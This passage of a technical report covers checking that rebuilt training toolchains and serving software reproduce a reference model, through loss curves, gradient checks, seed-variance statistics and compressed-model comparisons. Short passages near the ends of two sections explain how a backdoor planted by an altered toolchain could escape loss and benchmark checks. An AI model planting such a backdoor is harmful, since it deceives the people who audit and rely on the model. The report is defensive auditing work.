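The loss falls in all three rebuilds, but only B and C finish at the reference's loss, and only C matches the reference throughout training. Checking that the loss falls catches little besides faults that stop the model from learning. Comparing the final losses also catches lasting damage, like A's. Comparing the whole curves also catches damage that training later repairs, like B's, and shows roughly when a problem began.

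### When the loss falls and the model is wrong

Amazon checks training software with a system called Plumbline before its teams commit to long runs. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the system's results on five newly released language models and three training frameworks. In September and October 2026, an AI coding agent ran the checks and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. A human reviewer confirmed each problem.

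At least 16 of the silent faults were in runs that had passed Plumbline's convergence checks. Each check is a trial run of the full recipe, and most are 100 steps long. A run passes if it follows the recipe and trains stably to the end. Plumbline records how the loss compares with an earlier accepted run but doesn't yet use that comparison to decide whether a run passes. The 16 faults are therefore evidence against trusting a stable, falling loss, but they don't show how well comparing loss curves would have worked.

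One of these faults affected gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that divides part of its work among 32 small networks called experts. When a framework loaded the published weights, it transposed a matrix in every expert, swapping its rows and columns. A matrix with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) turns the input (1, 0) into (1, 3), but the transposed matrix turns it into (1, 2). Programs often catch this mistake because a two-by-three matrix becomes three-by-two and no longer fits. The experts' matrices were square, so the transposed versions still fit and the mistake was not apparent.

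Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to a typical probability of 23 percent, and 17.08 to about one in 26 million. Guessing at random among the 128,256 tokens in Open-1B's vocabulary would give a loss of 11.8, so the damaged model was giving high probability to wrong tokens. Its loss still fell during training, and it passed the convergence check. Anyone who knew the correct starting loss could have seen the fault before the first step. The agent found it by reading the code that converted the weights.

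Another fault canceled most of the training. The framework stored the weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits, and the optimizer, AdamW, updated them directly with a learning rate of 0.000005. AdamW typically moves a weight by roughly the learning rate in each step. But bf16 numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. A step of 0.000005 is much less than half that gap, so rounding returns the weight to its old value. A thousand such steps in one direction should move the weight by 0.005, a quarter of its size, but the weight doesn't change because each step starts from the same stored number.

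At this learning rate, only weights smaller than about 0.002 would typically change. Wen and colleagues found that 92 percent of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step kept their values, while the loss looked normal. Training programs usually avoid this problem by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights, in which small changes can accumulate. A reference run with such a copy would probably reach a lower loss after many steps, but a comparison over 100 steps might not show the difference.

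Wen and colleagues sort the 61 problems into seven patterns:

| What went wrong | Problems | Silent | First found by a convergence check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text or choice of tokens to learn from | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Layers split among chips, packed documents or other kernels | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| Particular text lengths | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Optimizer updates | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 5 | 5 | 0 |
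| Converting the weights between file formats | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Starting or connecting several machines | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 61 | 32 | 21 |

The convergence checks helped find crashes, hangs and out-of-memory errors, but only one of the 21 faults they found first was silent. Checks that compared a single part of training with a trusted reference were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent faults.

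The loss is a poor guide to problems with training text. In one case, the software left the token that ends a reply out of the tokens that GLM-5.3-Flash was supposed to learn, so the model was never trained to stop. Its loss fell as usual, because the software calculated the loss only over the tokens it had selected.

### MLPerf: the same mathematics and a limit on learning speed

In MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, companies compete to train a given model to a target quality in the least time. For fine-tuning the language model Llama 2 70B, the target is a loss of 0.925. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) explains why the organizers don't just count how many examples a system processes per second. Some changes that speed up the arithmetic make the model worse, and the damage can't be seen until the end of training. Error curves for different number formats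 may separate only after tens of passes through the data, so a close match early in training is weak evidence about the final model.

Competitors in MLPerf's closed division may rewrite the reference program in another framework, but the model and the training operations must stay mathematically equivalent. The requirement covers the distribution of the starting weights, the optimizer, the training schedule and the order of the data, but not rounding. Dell, a competitor, lists ten approved number formats in its *MLPerf Training introduction*, down to 4-bit integers.

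Mathematical equivalence is harder to achieve than it sounds, because frameworks use the same name for different formulas. Many optimizers have momentum, meaning that each step continues part of the previous step's movement. Mattson and colleagues give two versions, where w is a weight, m its momentum, α the share of momentum that carries over, and η the learning rate:

version 1: m = α × m + η × gradient, then w = w − m

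version 2: m = α × m + gradient, then w = w − η × m

The two versions agree as long as η stays constant. Suppose α is 0.9, the gradient is 1 in the first step and 0 in the second, and η drops from 0.1 to 0.01 between the steps. Both versions move the weight by 0.1 in the first step. In the second, version 1 moves it by 0.09 and version 2 by 0.009. Caffe uses version 1, while PyTorch and TensorFlow use version 2. The difference is often tiny, but with large batches it can keep a model from training well. If a recipe specifies only "momentum 0.9", the version used depends on the toolchain.

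MLPerf's reviewers can read the submitted code, but they also check how fast each model learns. The standard for this comes from reference convergence points, which record how much training the reference program needs to reach the target. In MLCommons' *Contributing*, a guide from the consortium that runs MLPerf, the authors of a reference program must measure at least three batch sizes. They must also use at least twice as many seeds as the number of runs that a competitor has to submit. The guide gives these figures, among others:

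| Task and batch size | Average number of training samples to reach the target | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, batch of 16 | 161,587 | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, batch of 128 | 345,907 | 7% |
| BERT, batch of 256 | 2,552,704 | 9% |
| Llama 2 70B fine-tuning, batch of 8 | 3,187 | 10% |

Any fair comparison of learning speed needs a measured run-to-run spread, which these percentages provide. It must also use the same batch size, since Llama 3.1 8B needed more than twice as many samples with the larger batch.

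The spread depends on where the organizers set the target. If two sound runs differ in loss by 0.005, one reaches the target 100 steps after the other where the curve falls by 0.05 every thousand steps, but 5,000 steps after it where the curve falls by only 0.001. The guide therefore recommends a target just after the bend in the curve, beyond the noisy early phase but before the long flat part. The same gap between two toolchains can look negligible in loss and serious in training time.

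The starting checkpoint also affects how closely loss curves match. For its Llama 3.1 405B benchmark, MLCommons planned to start all runs from a checkpoint it had trained on 32 billion tokens, but dropped the plan because the resulting curves varied too much. That fits the finding by Kwok and colleagues that networks are most sensitive to small disturbances early in training.

MLPerf limits only how fast a submission can learn. According to Dell, the reference sets a minimum number of epochs, and the checker is used to find submissions that learn faster than that. According to MLCommons' results page, *MLPerf Training*, the organizers adjust the result of a run that needed fewer epochs than the reference with the same settings. For example, if a run took 40 minutes and four epochs but the reference needs five, the adjusted time would be about 50 minutes. Competitors can tune a few settings,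 such as the batch size and learning rate for Llama 3.1 8B, but MLCommons requires them to match the behavior that the reference points define.

This makes sense in a race, because a model that learns suspiciously fast may have had an easier task, while one that learns slowly delays its own team. An auditor would need to limit how slowly the model can learn as well as how fast, because a faulty kernel that made the model need 20 percent more text could pass MLPerf's test as long as the model eventually reached the target.

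### One specification, two independent programs

Tran and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, compared loss curves from the first training step. They adapted Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 596 million weights, to 168,574 medical exam questions and written answers. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones called an adapter. Their adapter had about 10 million weights.

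A single configuration file set the optimizer, the learning rate, the batch size, the text length, the 32-bit number format and the evaluation procedure, and it overrode any framework default that differed. Tran and Dang then trained the model with PyTorch and with numbat, a framework they had written from scratch in the programming language Zig. The two training stacks (the software that runs the training) share no code.

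They compared the stacks at four levels, so that a failure at an early level would explain later ones:

1. Arithmetic: the results of single operations, and the held-out loss before training.
2. Loading: every weight after each program had read the published model.
3. Text: the exact tokens each program produced from the same record, including where the answer began.
4. Training: the held-out loss at 42 points, and the size of the gradients.

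Before training, both stacks gave the same held-out loss to six decimal places, 3.672389. They then trained for 10,536 steps and measured the loss every 250 steps on the same 512 held-out examples. The losses differed by 0.134 percent on average and by 0.316 percent at most. PyTorch finished at 2.1668 and numbat at 2.1635. The median gradient sizes were also close, at 3.238 and 3.240.

The equal starting loss is strong evidence that both programs loaded the same weights, read the evaluation text the same way and computed the same predictions. Tran and Dang recommend checking it first because it takes only minutes. If a model starts from random weights, its developers don't need a second program, because the expected loss is close to ln(C), where C is the number of possible answers. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) includes this among 18 quick checks that need only one batch of data. But the starting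 loss doesn't test the optimizer, later batches or communication among chips. Gwardys found that such early checks could catch only three of 18 real silent training errors in another project's public collection.

### How much a gap of 0.134 percent proves

Tran and Dang acknowledge that they can't say whether 0.134 percent is small. They used one seed and didn't measure the run-to-run spread.

A fault at Amazon shows how much such a measurement helps. When engineers resumed the training of GLM-5.3-Flash from a checkpoint, the optimizer failed to restore its count of completed steps. The resumed run's loss differed from an uninterrupted run's by up to 3.7 percent. Wen and colleagues had also repeated the uninterrupted run and found differences of at most 0.02 percent, so the largest difference after the fault was more than 180 times the normal variation between runs. That baseline applies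 only to this model and setup, so it can't be used for Qwen3-0.6B.

Tran and Dang also argue that the gap is harmless because the difference between the two curves changed sign 12 times, whereas they would expect a systematic error to keep one curve above the other. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a random sign would change about 20 times in 42 evaluations, and the loss in numbat was 0.078 percent lower on average. Neighboring points on a loss curve aren't independent, so long stretches with one sign can occur by chance, but the pattern doesn't rule out a small systematic difference.

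Two more runs provide a rough substitute for the missing baseline. Tran and Dang wrote separate training loops in Python and Zig that used numbat's kernels, and these runs differed from PyTorch by 0.060 and 0.151 percent on average. All three numbat runs shared the same arithmetic, so something else must explain the variation among them. Possible causes include differences in batch composition between implementations and an interruption in the main numbat run, which resumed late in training without the optimizer's running averages. The gap between the stacks is therefore no larger than differences that arise with the same kernels. That is reassuring, but a small kernel fault could go unnoticed within a gap of that size.

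### Which checks exposed the 17 faults

The comparison exposed 17 faults that Tran and Dang had missed while developing each program by itself. Not all were silent, since five stopped the program or caused an obvious error. They list the check that exposed each one:

| Fault | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Text in the wrong chat layout | Comparing the text, training curves |
| Adapter attached in the wrong place | Training curves |
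| Wrong gradients from a matrix multiplication | Test of the operation, training curves |
| Memory setting of an attention kernel | Test of the operation, comparison before training |
| Memory options silently ignored | Comparison before training |
| Reading more training data than necessary | Comparing the text |
| Settings lost when work moved between threads | Another programming language |
| GPU memory not released | Another programming language |
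| No way for two parts of a program to own the same weights | Another programming language |
| Evaluation without the adapter | Training curves, another programming language |
| Seven others, including an ignored precision setting | None marked |

The most harmful fault was a wrong chat layout. Chat models learn from text in a fixed layout, with markers showing who is speaking. Qwen3's layout also places an empty reasoning block at the start of the final answer. One program used a generic layout instead, which raised its held-out loss 0.15 (5.8 percent) above the reference, even though all its ordinary training measurements looked normal. Correcting the adapter's position and the matrix multiplication changed the loss by only 0.0003.

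That ratio comes from one model and a few faults, so it doesn't establish a general rule about where damage occurs. But Amazon's results suggest the same pattern, with 11 silent faults in text preparation. A test of numerical kernels would find none of them, because the kernels correctly process whatever tokens they receive. An auditor can look for such faults with little effort by comparing the tokens that two programs produce from a few records.

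The table is less reliable as a guide to which check works best. Tran and Dang reconstructed it from their development notes, and they note that testing in a different order could have led them to credit other checks. They propose reintroducing the faults one at a time and running every check against each. The table lists no successful check for seven faults, although the researchers say that comparing implementations led to every discovery.

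### Three kinds of independence

A second program helps find mistakes it doesn't share with the first. Tran and Dang distinguish three ways programs can be independent, each of which exposes different faults.

Two programs have stack independence if they use different kernels and code for computing gradients. PyTorch and numbat are independent in this way, so they are unlikely to contain the same arithmetic mistake. Two programs have orchestration independence if their training loops were written separately but use the same kernels. Comparing them can reveal a mistake in saving checkpoints or calling the optimizer, but a kernel with the wrong formula would affect both.

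Runtime independence concerns the system that runs a language's programs and manages their memory and threads. Tran and Dang ran the same numbat kernels from six languages, including Go and Rust. In Go, a calculation can move from one thread to another partway through. Numbat stored a separate setting for each thread that turned gradient calculation on or off, so a calculation could start with the setting on and continue with it off. The error appeared at a different layer in every run, and neither Python nor Zig could have produced it.

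Another fault slowed training without changing the losses. Go automatically frees memory that a program no longer needs, but it tracks only main memory. Each array occupied eight bytes there and tens of megabytes on the GPU, so main memory use stayed too low to trigger a cleanup. By the twentieth step, training was 2.6 times slower.

Programs in six languages that run the same kernels test the arithmetic only once. For an auditor who suspects the toolchain, what the programs share therefore matters more than how many there are. PyTorch and numbat have separate code, but both ran on NVIDIA GPUs in one Windows workstation with the same driver, so an altered driver could have affected both. They also shared the training data and the specification. If the specification had named the wrong chat layout, both losses would have been too high and the curves would still have matched. Similarly, diverse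 double-compiling does not detect flaws in the source code.

### Comparing the gradients of a single step

Plumbline compares the gradients from one training step rather than training a whole model on a second stack. It runs the step in the framework and in a separate implementation, starting from the same weights and text. Rounding differences don't have time to accumulate in a single step, and a gradient contains a number for every weight rather than one average loss.

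The separate implementation usually comes from the model's official release. It runs on an ordinary processor with 32-bit numbers and one document at a time, so it shares no kernels with the framework and doesn't split the work among chips. Plumbline keeps the test small by using only enough of the model's first layers to include every type. It repeats the test with different settings, usually changing one at a time, because a layer may be correct on one chip but wrong when eight chips share it.

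For each group of weights, such as those in the attention layers, Plumbline calculates a relative error in the same way as TTrace:

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ ÷ ‖g_ref‖

Here g is the framework's gradient, g_ref is the reference's, and the lines mean length. Plumbline then measures two kinds of harmless noise in the same way. F₁ is the difference between two runs of the unchanged recipe, and F₂ is the difference between the reference's results in 16-bit and 32-bit formats. The group fails if:

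s > 4 × the larger of F₁ and F₂

Suppose F₁ is 0.002 and F₂ is 0.01, so the limit is 0.04. In one real fault, the program added up the chips' results twice, so when eight chips shared the work, a set of weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash received eight times its correct gradient. For those weights alone, s would be 7. If their correct gradient were 1 percent as long as the whole group's, s for the group would be about 0.07, still above the limit.

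Wen and colleagues examined these results for three models on three frameworks. In runs without a known defect, the error was at most 3.44 times the larger noise value. In steps that had a known defect and failed the check, it was at least 4.35 times that value. A limit of 4 narrowly separates the two groups. The 4.35 figure leaves out any defective steps that passed, so it doesn't show how many faults the check misses.

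In the example above, an altered kernel would pass even if its gradients were off by 1 percent. The check also can't detect a bug in the official implementation if the framework uses the same code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had no suitable implementation to compare with, so Plumbline gave no pass-or-fail result for its layers.

Plumbline requires an exact match where only one answer is correct. For example, it tests weight conversion by training for one step with a learning rate of zero and then exporting the model. The weights should not have changed, so every exported weight has to equal the original bit for bit.

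### Alterations too small or too rare for a loss curve

The average remaining gap in loss between PyTorch and numbat was about 0.003. The wrong chat layout had an effect fifty times as large, so comparing loss curves would easily reveal a similar fault. The two arithmetic faults had an effect only a tenth the size of the gap, so held-out loss alone would be an unreliable way to find another fault that small. Tran and Dang credit the comparison of training curves, which included the gradients, with exposing both arithmetic faults.

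A backdoor can have an even smaller effect on the loss. Suppose an altered toolchain produces a model that behaves differently on one token in a million, raising the loss on that token by 10. The average loss then rises by 0.00001. If the trigger never appears in the 512 held-out examples, the backdoor doesn't change the measured loss, so even an exact match between the two programs' losses wouldn't rule it out.

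Tran and Dang also suggest comparing the models' predictions on a fixed set of inputs, because equal average losses can hide different answers.

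## Retrained with another seed: equal scores, different answers

Models with equal evaluation scores can give different answers, as can models with equal average losses. When researchers retrain a model with another seed, its scores usually stay close to the original's, but many of its individual answers change. Comparing scores is therefore a reasonable way to check whether a rebuilt model does the same job, but it detects only toolchain changes that make the model noticeably better or worse.

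### What a gap between two scores means

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. Another 1,000 questions of the same kind would give a slightly different score, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For a score p on N questions:

standard error = √[p × (1 − p) ÷ N] = √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 points

If two such models each answer a separate set of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores is √2 times that of a single score, or about 1.8 points. The gap must reach 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.5 points, to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The gap must be much larger on small tests. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates that two models near 50 percent on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, would have to differ by 11 points.

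A tester can do better by giving both models the same questions. Those that both models get right or both get wrong then cancel out, and only questions that exactly one model gets right add noise. If these make up a share d of the test and the scores are nearly equal:

standard error of the gap ≈ √(d ÷ N)

With 1,000 questions and a d of 10 percent, the standard error is 1 point, so a gap of about 2 points is detectable. Language models that choose words partly at random add more noise, because they may answer the same question differently each time. Averaging several attempts per question reduces this noise. On HumanEval, testing both models on the same problems and averaging the attempts lowers the smallest detectable gap from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

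Models can disagree widely even when their scores are nearly or exactly equal. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Illusion of Equivalency* that if two models each answer a fraction *a* of the questions correctly, the fraction they both get right can lie anywhere between 2*a* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and *a*. For two models that score 80 percent, the range is 60 to 80 percent. At the lower end, each model alone is right on a further 20 percent of the test, so they differ in correctness on 40 percent of it.

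### A hundred copies of BERT

An early experiment showed how misleading a standard test can be. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pre-trained copy of BERT, a Google language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

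All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the standard test. On average, a pair of models chose the same label for 93.1 percent of the examples. A second test used sentence pairs in which shared words are misleading. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both sentences contain the same words. On swaps like this, the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent and averaged 19 percent, while guessing would give 50 percent.

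Many of the models had apparently learned the shortcut of assuming that a second sentence follows from the first if the first contains all its words. The standard test came from the same source as the training examples, so the shortcut worked there too. A later paper, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), describes follow-up work that found the models using sentence structure and those using the shortcut in separate basins. Different seeds had led the models to different solutions, which the standard score did not distinguish.

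Recent grammar tests give more stable results. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training setups. The seeds barely differed in most of the 3,264 combinations, and the phenomena that varied most were generally ones the models had learned poorly. These tests only measure whether a model gives the grammatical sentence of a pair the higher probability, which is a simpler task than judging what a sentence implies. A comparison of three seeds can also easily miss an unusual outcome. If one seed in ten produces it, there is a 73 percent chance that none of the three will.

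### Fifty pre-training runs

McCoy and colleagues repeated only the fine-tuning, and they suspected that repeating the pre-training would produce more variation. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, later repeated the pre-training of Pythia, a family of open language models. They added 45 runs to five existing ones, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each seed changed the starting weights and how the program shuffled the text and packed it into batches. The code, settings and text collection stayed the same.

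Average scores were similar across seeds, but individual answers were not. The researchers measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25 percent, this means two models gave the same answer to 62.5 percent of the questions. κ was higher early in training, at about 0.7, possibly because all the models first favored the same wrong answers.

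On several of the harder tests, every model did about as well as guessing. Equal scores on such a test are almost no evidence about the toolchain, because a badly damaged model would also score at chance. Open-1B's 25.9 percent on MMLU has this problem.

Two of the 50 runs, both among the ten largest models, were outliers with sudden jumps in the loss and unusually low final scores. Nothing had changed except the seed. An auditor whose only rebuild was one of these runs could easily blame the toolchain. Statistics of the weights showed that the two runs were unusual long before their scores fell, but the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict the final scores reliably.

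Single skills can vary more than average scores. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues used the same models to study when a model learns to continue a repeated sequence of numbers (*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, 2026). Some of the smaller models never learned it. All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million did, but at different points in training and usually quite suddenly.

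Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that scores for some skills fall into two clusters across seeds, depending on whether the model learned the skill. An average and a standard deviation describe these scores poorly. Suppose 80 percent of unaltered rebuilds learn a skill. An auditor who makes three such rebuilds has a 51 percent chance of seeing only successes. If a fourth then fails, the auditor might wrongly take this as evidence that it was altered.

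Variation between seeds can also exceed the error bars people usually report. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a 1,000-question test with a sampling error of ±3.4 points, on which changing only the fine-tuning seed produced a spread about twice as large. The researchers had been comparing training recipes on differences smaller than that spread. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests the effect of first training a 3-billion-weight model on artificial data. The main benefit appeared with all three seeds, but a smaller one, better recall of exact text, became a slight loss with one seed.

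### Compressed models that keep their scores

Developers often compress a finished model, for example by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. This doesn't involve retraining, so seeds can't explain any differences in the compressed model's answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared six such methods on seven tests. Accuracy changed by no more than 2 points, but up to 13.6 percent of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

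These changes cancel out surprisingly well, given that a wrong answer to a four-option question can change to another wrong answer. Dutta and colleagues' explanation is that models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so a small disturbance is more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. In one 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B, 5.0 percent of the right answers and 13.2 percent of the wrong ones changed. At those rates, a model with 600 of 1,000 answers right would lose 30 of them, and 53 of its wrong answers would change. If half of those 53 became right, the score would fall by only about 0.4 percentage points.

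Public test records show the same pattern on a larger scale. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two scores were exactly equal in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. Across the 145, a median of 7.2 percent of questions changed between right and wrong. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right.

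Singh also distinguishes between failing to find a difference and showing that two models are equivalent. To show equivalence, a tester chooses a margin m in advance and then tests whether the true gap is smaller. If the models really are equally accurate, the number of questions needed for an 80 percent chance of success is:

N = (2.49 ÷ m)² × d

In a typical comparison, d was 12 percent. A margin of 2 points then requires 1,855 questions, and a margin of 1 point requires 7,420. Most of the published tests were too small to settle the matter either way:

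| | Community copies of 2023-era models | Newer vendor releases |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median gap in score | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Median share of questions that changed between right and wrong | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Shown to be equivalent within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Shown to differ | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

The percentages add up to slightly more than 100 because a few pairs differed detectably but by less than 2 points.

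Small choices in the toolchain can also change which compression method looks better. GPTQ and AWQ, two common methods, both use a sample of text to determine how to round a model's weights. In Singh's experiment, using a different sample from the same source reversed their ranking in five of eight comparisons.

A tester can also measure how often two models' top choices for the next token differ. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) relates this rate to total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the models' probabilities. If one model gives "yes" 60 percent and "no" 40 percent, and the other gives them 55 and 45 percent, the total variation is 0.05. Across 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models, the share of top choices that changed was usually close to the average total variation, with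 a median ratio of 1.05. An average of 0.05 would mean about five changed choices per hundred tokens. The rule was less accurate on code for two of the models, and Felicio didn't test it on models from separate training runs.

Even if two models rarely differ in their choice of next token, most of their long answers can differ. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a compressed version of Qwen3-8B designed to keep the original's output probabilities. When both models were given the same text, 1.9 percent of their next-token choices differed. If those differences were independent, only about 15 percent of 100-token answers would be identical.

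### Networks with different training histories

One fault that Zhou and colleagues mention is a data loader delivering the right data in the wrong order. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) studied how long the effects of a changed order last in small image classifiers trained on handwritten digits. The experiment used 20 seeds, each with a pair of networks that started from the same weights. One network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with identical batches, for 10,000 steps.

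Mutlu counted a pair of networks as matched once both reached at least 97 percent accuracy and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Sixteen of the 20 pairs met this standard. When they met it, the two networks in a pair still disagreed on an average of 3.06 percent of their predictions. That is roughly the sum of their error rates, so they mostly made different mistakes.

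The networks also represented the images differently. Mutlu's measure of this difference is zero when two networks treat the same images as similar, and it averaged 0.139 in the matched pairs. In a longer experiment with five pairs, it was 0.190 after 50,000 shared steps, although the accuracies were only 0.18 points apart. The difference persisted in another experiment where both networks saw all ten digits from the beginning and only the order of upright and rotated images changed.

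An accuracy test would have missed the altered order in most of these pairs. The 3.06 percent is also hard to interpret, because Mutlu didn't measure how much disagreement a harmless change would cause. Summers and Dinneen found that changing one bit of one weight made image classifiers disagree on about a tenth of their test images. Those images were harder to classify, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the result shows that models can disagree without a serious fault.

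### Whether two checkpoints respond alike to further training

Developers often fine-tune a model after its initial training, so a rebuild may also need to respond to new training as the original would. Truong (2026) tested this idea on a very small scale in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*. The model was a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It learned addition modulo 97, where counting returns to 0 at 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13.

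Truong took 114 checkpoints from 20 training runs and continued each one in two ways. One copy trained normally. For the other, Truong tripled the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, for 200 steps and then restored it. Both copies used the same batches. The response was the difference between their held-out losses after 500 steps. Truong repeated this three times per checkpoint with new batches, then calculated how much of the variation came from the checkpoints themselves:

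variance between checkpoints ÷ (variance between checkpoints + variance between repeats) = 0.1334 ÷ (0.1334 + 0.00945) ≈ 0.93

Each checkpoint therefore responded in much the same way each time, but differently from the other checkpoints. After 2,000 steps the figure had fallen to 0.53 because random differences between the continuations had grown.

Truong then tried to predict, without further training, which checkpoints would respond alike. Fifteen measurements of the weights, representations and gradients helped to predict responses within a run, but they didn't reliably identify checkpoints from different runs that would respond alike. Matching across runs was 16.1 percent better with these measurements than with only the losses and the overall size of the weights, but the improvement was at least as large in 30 percent of the control tests, in which Truong shuffled the additional measurements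 between runs.

If a rebuild is meant for fine-tuning, this is a reason to test directly how it responds to further training. An auditor could give the original and the rebuild the same short course of training and compare the results. Truong studied only one task, one tiny model and one kind of disturbance, so it is unclear how well such a test would work on a large language model.

### The case for scores

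If a rebuilt model only needs to do the same job, changed answers may not matter. A company whose model sorts customer messages with 95 percent accuracy may be satisfied with a replacement that makes different mistakes at the same rate. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough when the benchmark closely matches the intended use. Requiring the same answers would also rule out most honest rebuilds, since the Pythia models often gave different answers from one another even though their toolchain never changed.

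Scores are also easy to compare. A tester needs only the models' answers, even if the models use different chips, number formats or neuron orders.

Test scores sometimes exaggerate the differences between seeds. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports on 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. For the smaller model, the standard deviation between runs was 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Most of the variation came from the particular questions in the test. For the larger model, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the variation reflected real differences between runs.

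These arguments depend on testing the model on the job it will be used for. Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models with many changed answers were significantly worse in open conversation, even when their multiple-choice accuracy had held up. The tester also has to choose in advance how large a difference still counts as equivalent. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original and found none with a numerical margin stated beforehand.

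### Which alterations change a score

Benchmark scores work best for detecting changes that damage a model broadly. Suppose the scores of models rebuilt with the same toolchain have a standard deviation of 1 point. With one rebuild from each of two toolchains, the gap would have to be about 2.8 points to be distinguishable from run-to-run variation. With five from each, the averages would have to differ by about 1.2 points. Halving the detectable gap takes four times as many rebuilds, which soon becomes too expensive for a large model. A kernel that lowers the score by half a point would therefore probably go unnoticed.

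Some serious alterations may not lower the score. Like held-out loss, a benchmark misses a backdoor whose trigger it doesn't contain, and anyone who alters a toolchain on purpose can first check that scores on public benchmarks don't drop. A multiple-choice test could also miss Amazon's fault with the token that ends a reply, because the model only has to pick an option and never has to stop writing. A test with free-form answers would be more likely to catch it. The standard test that McCoy and colleagues used would miss an alteration that made more models learn the word-matching shortcut.

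The software that grades the answers can also introduce errors. Singh changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from the same model-written text, and the reported accuracy on a set of math problems rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent. A team that used different filters for the original and the rebuild could therefore measure a large gap between identical models, while using the same faulty filter for both could hide a real difference.

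Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that cancel out in a score, but retrained models normally disagree on many answers anyway. An alteration that changes 2 percent of the answers is hard to notice if a new seed changes a third of them. The comparison is much more sensitive when both sides run the same weights, because then no differences come from training.

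## Same weights, altered serving software: tests of fine-grained behavior

The software that serves a trained model groups each request with other users' requests, computes probabilities for the next token, and picks a token. A fault in any of these steps can change the answers even if the weights are unchanged. Behavioral tests check for such faults by comparing a server's outputs with those of a trusted copy of the model, or with the server's own earlier outputs. They can detect a small change that affects most answers, but they easily miss one that affects only a few inputs.

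### Three faults in Claude's servers

In August and September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models received worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces this to three overlapping faults. The company runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same answer quality on all of them, a standard of functional equivalence.

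| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 5 | A routing error began sending about 0.8 percent of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts |
| August 25–26 | A wrong setting on TPU servers began to produce out-of-place tokens, and new code for choosing tokens triggered a compiler fault |
| August 29 | A routine change in how servers share traffic made the routing error more common |
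| August 31 | In the worst hour, the routing error affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests |
| September 2 | Anthropic reversed the wrong setting |
| September 4 | Anthropic corrected the routing and withdrew the new code for Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| September 12 | Anthropic withdrew the new code for Claude Opus 3 |

About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. The wrong setting was easier to notice because it sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

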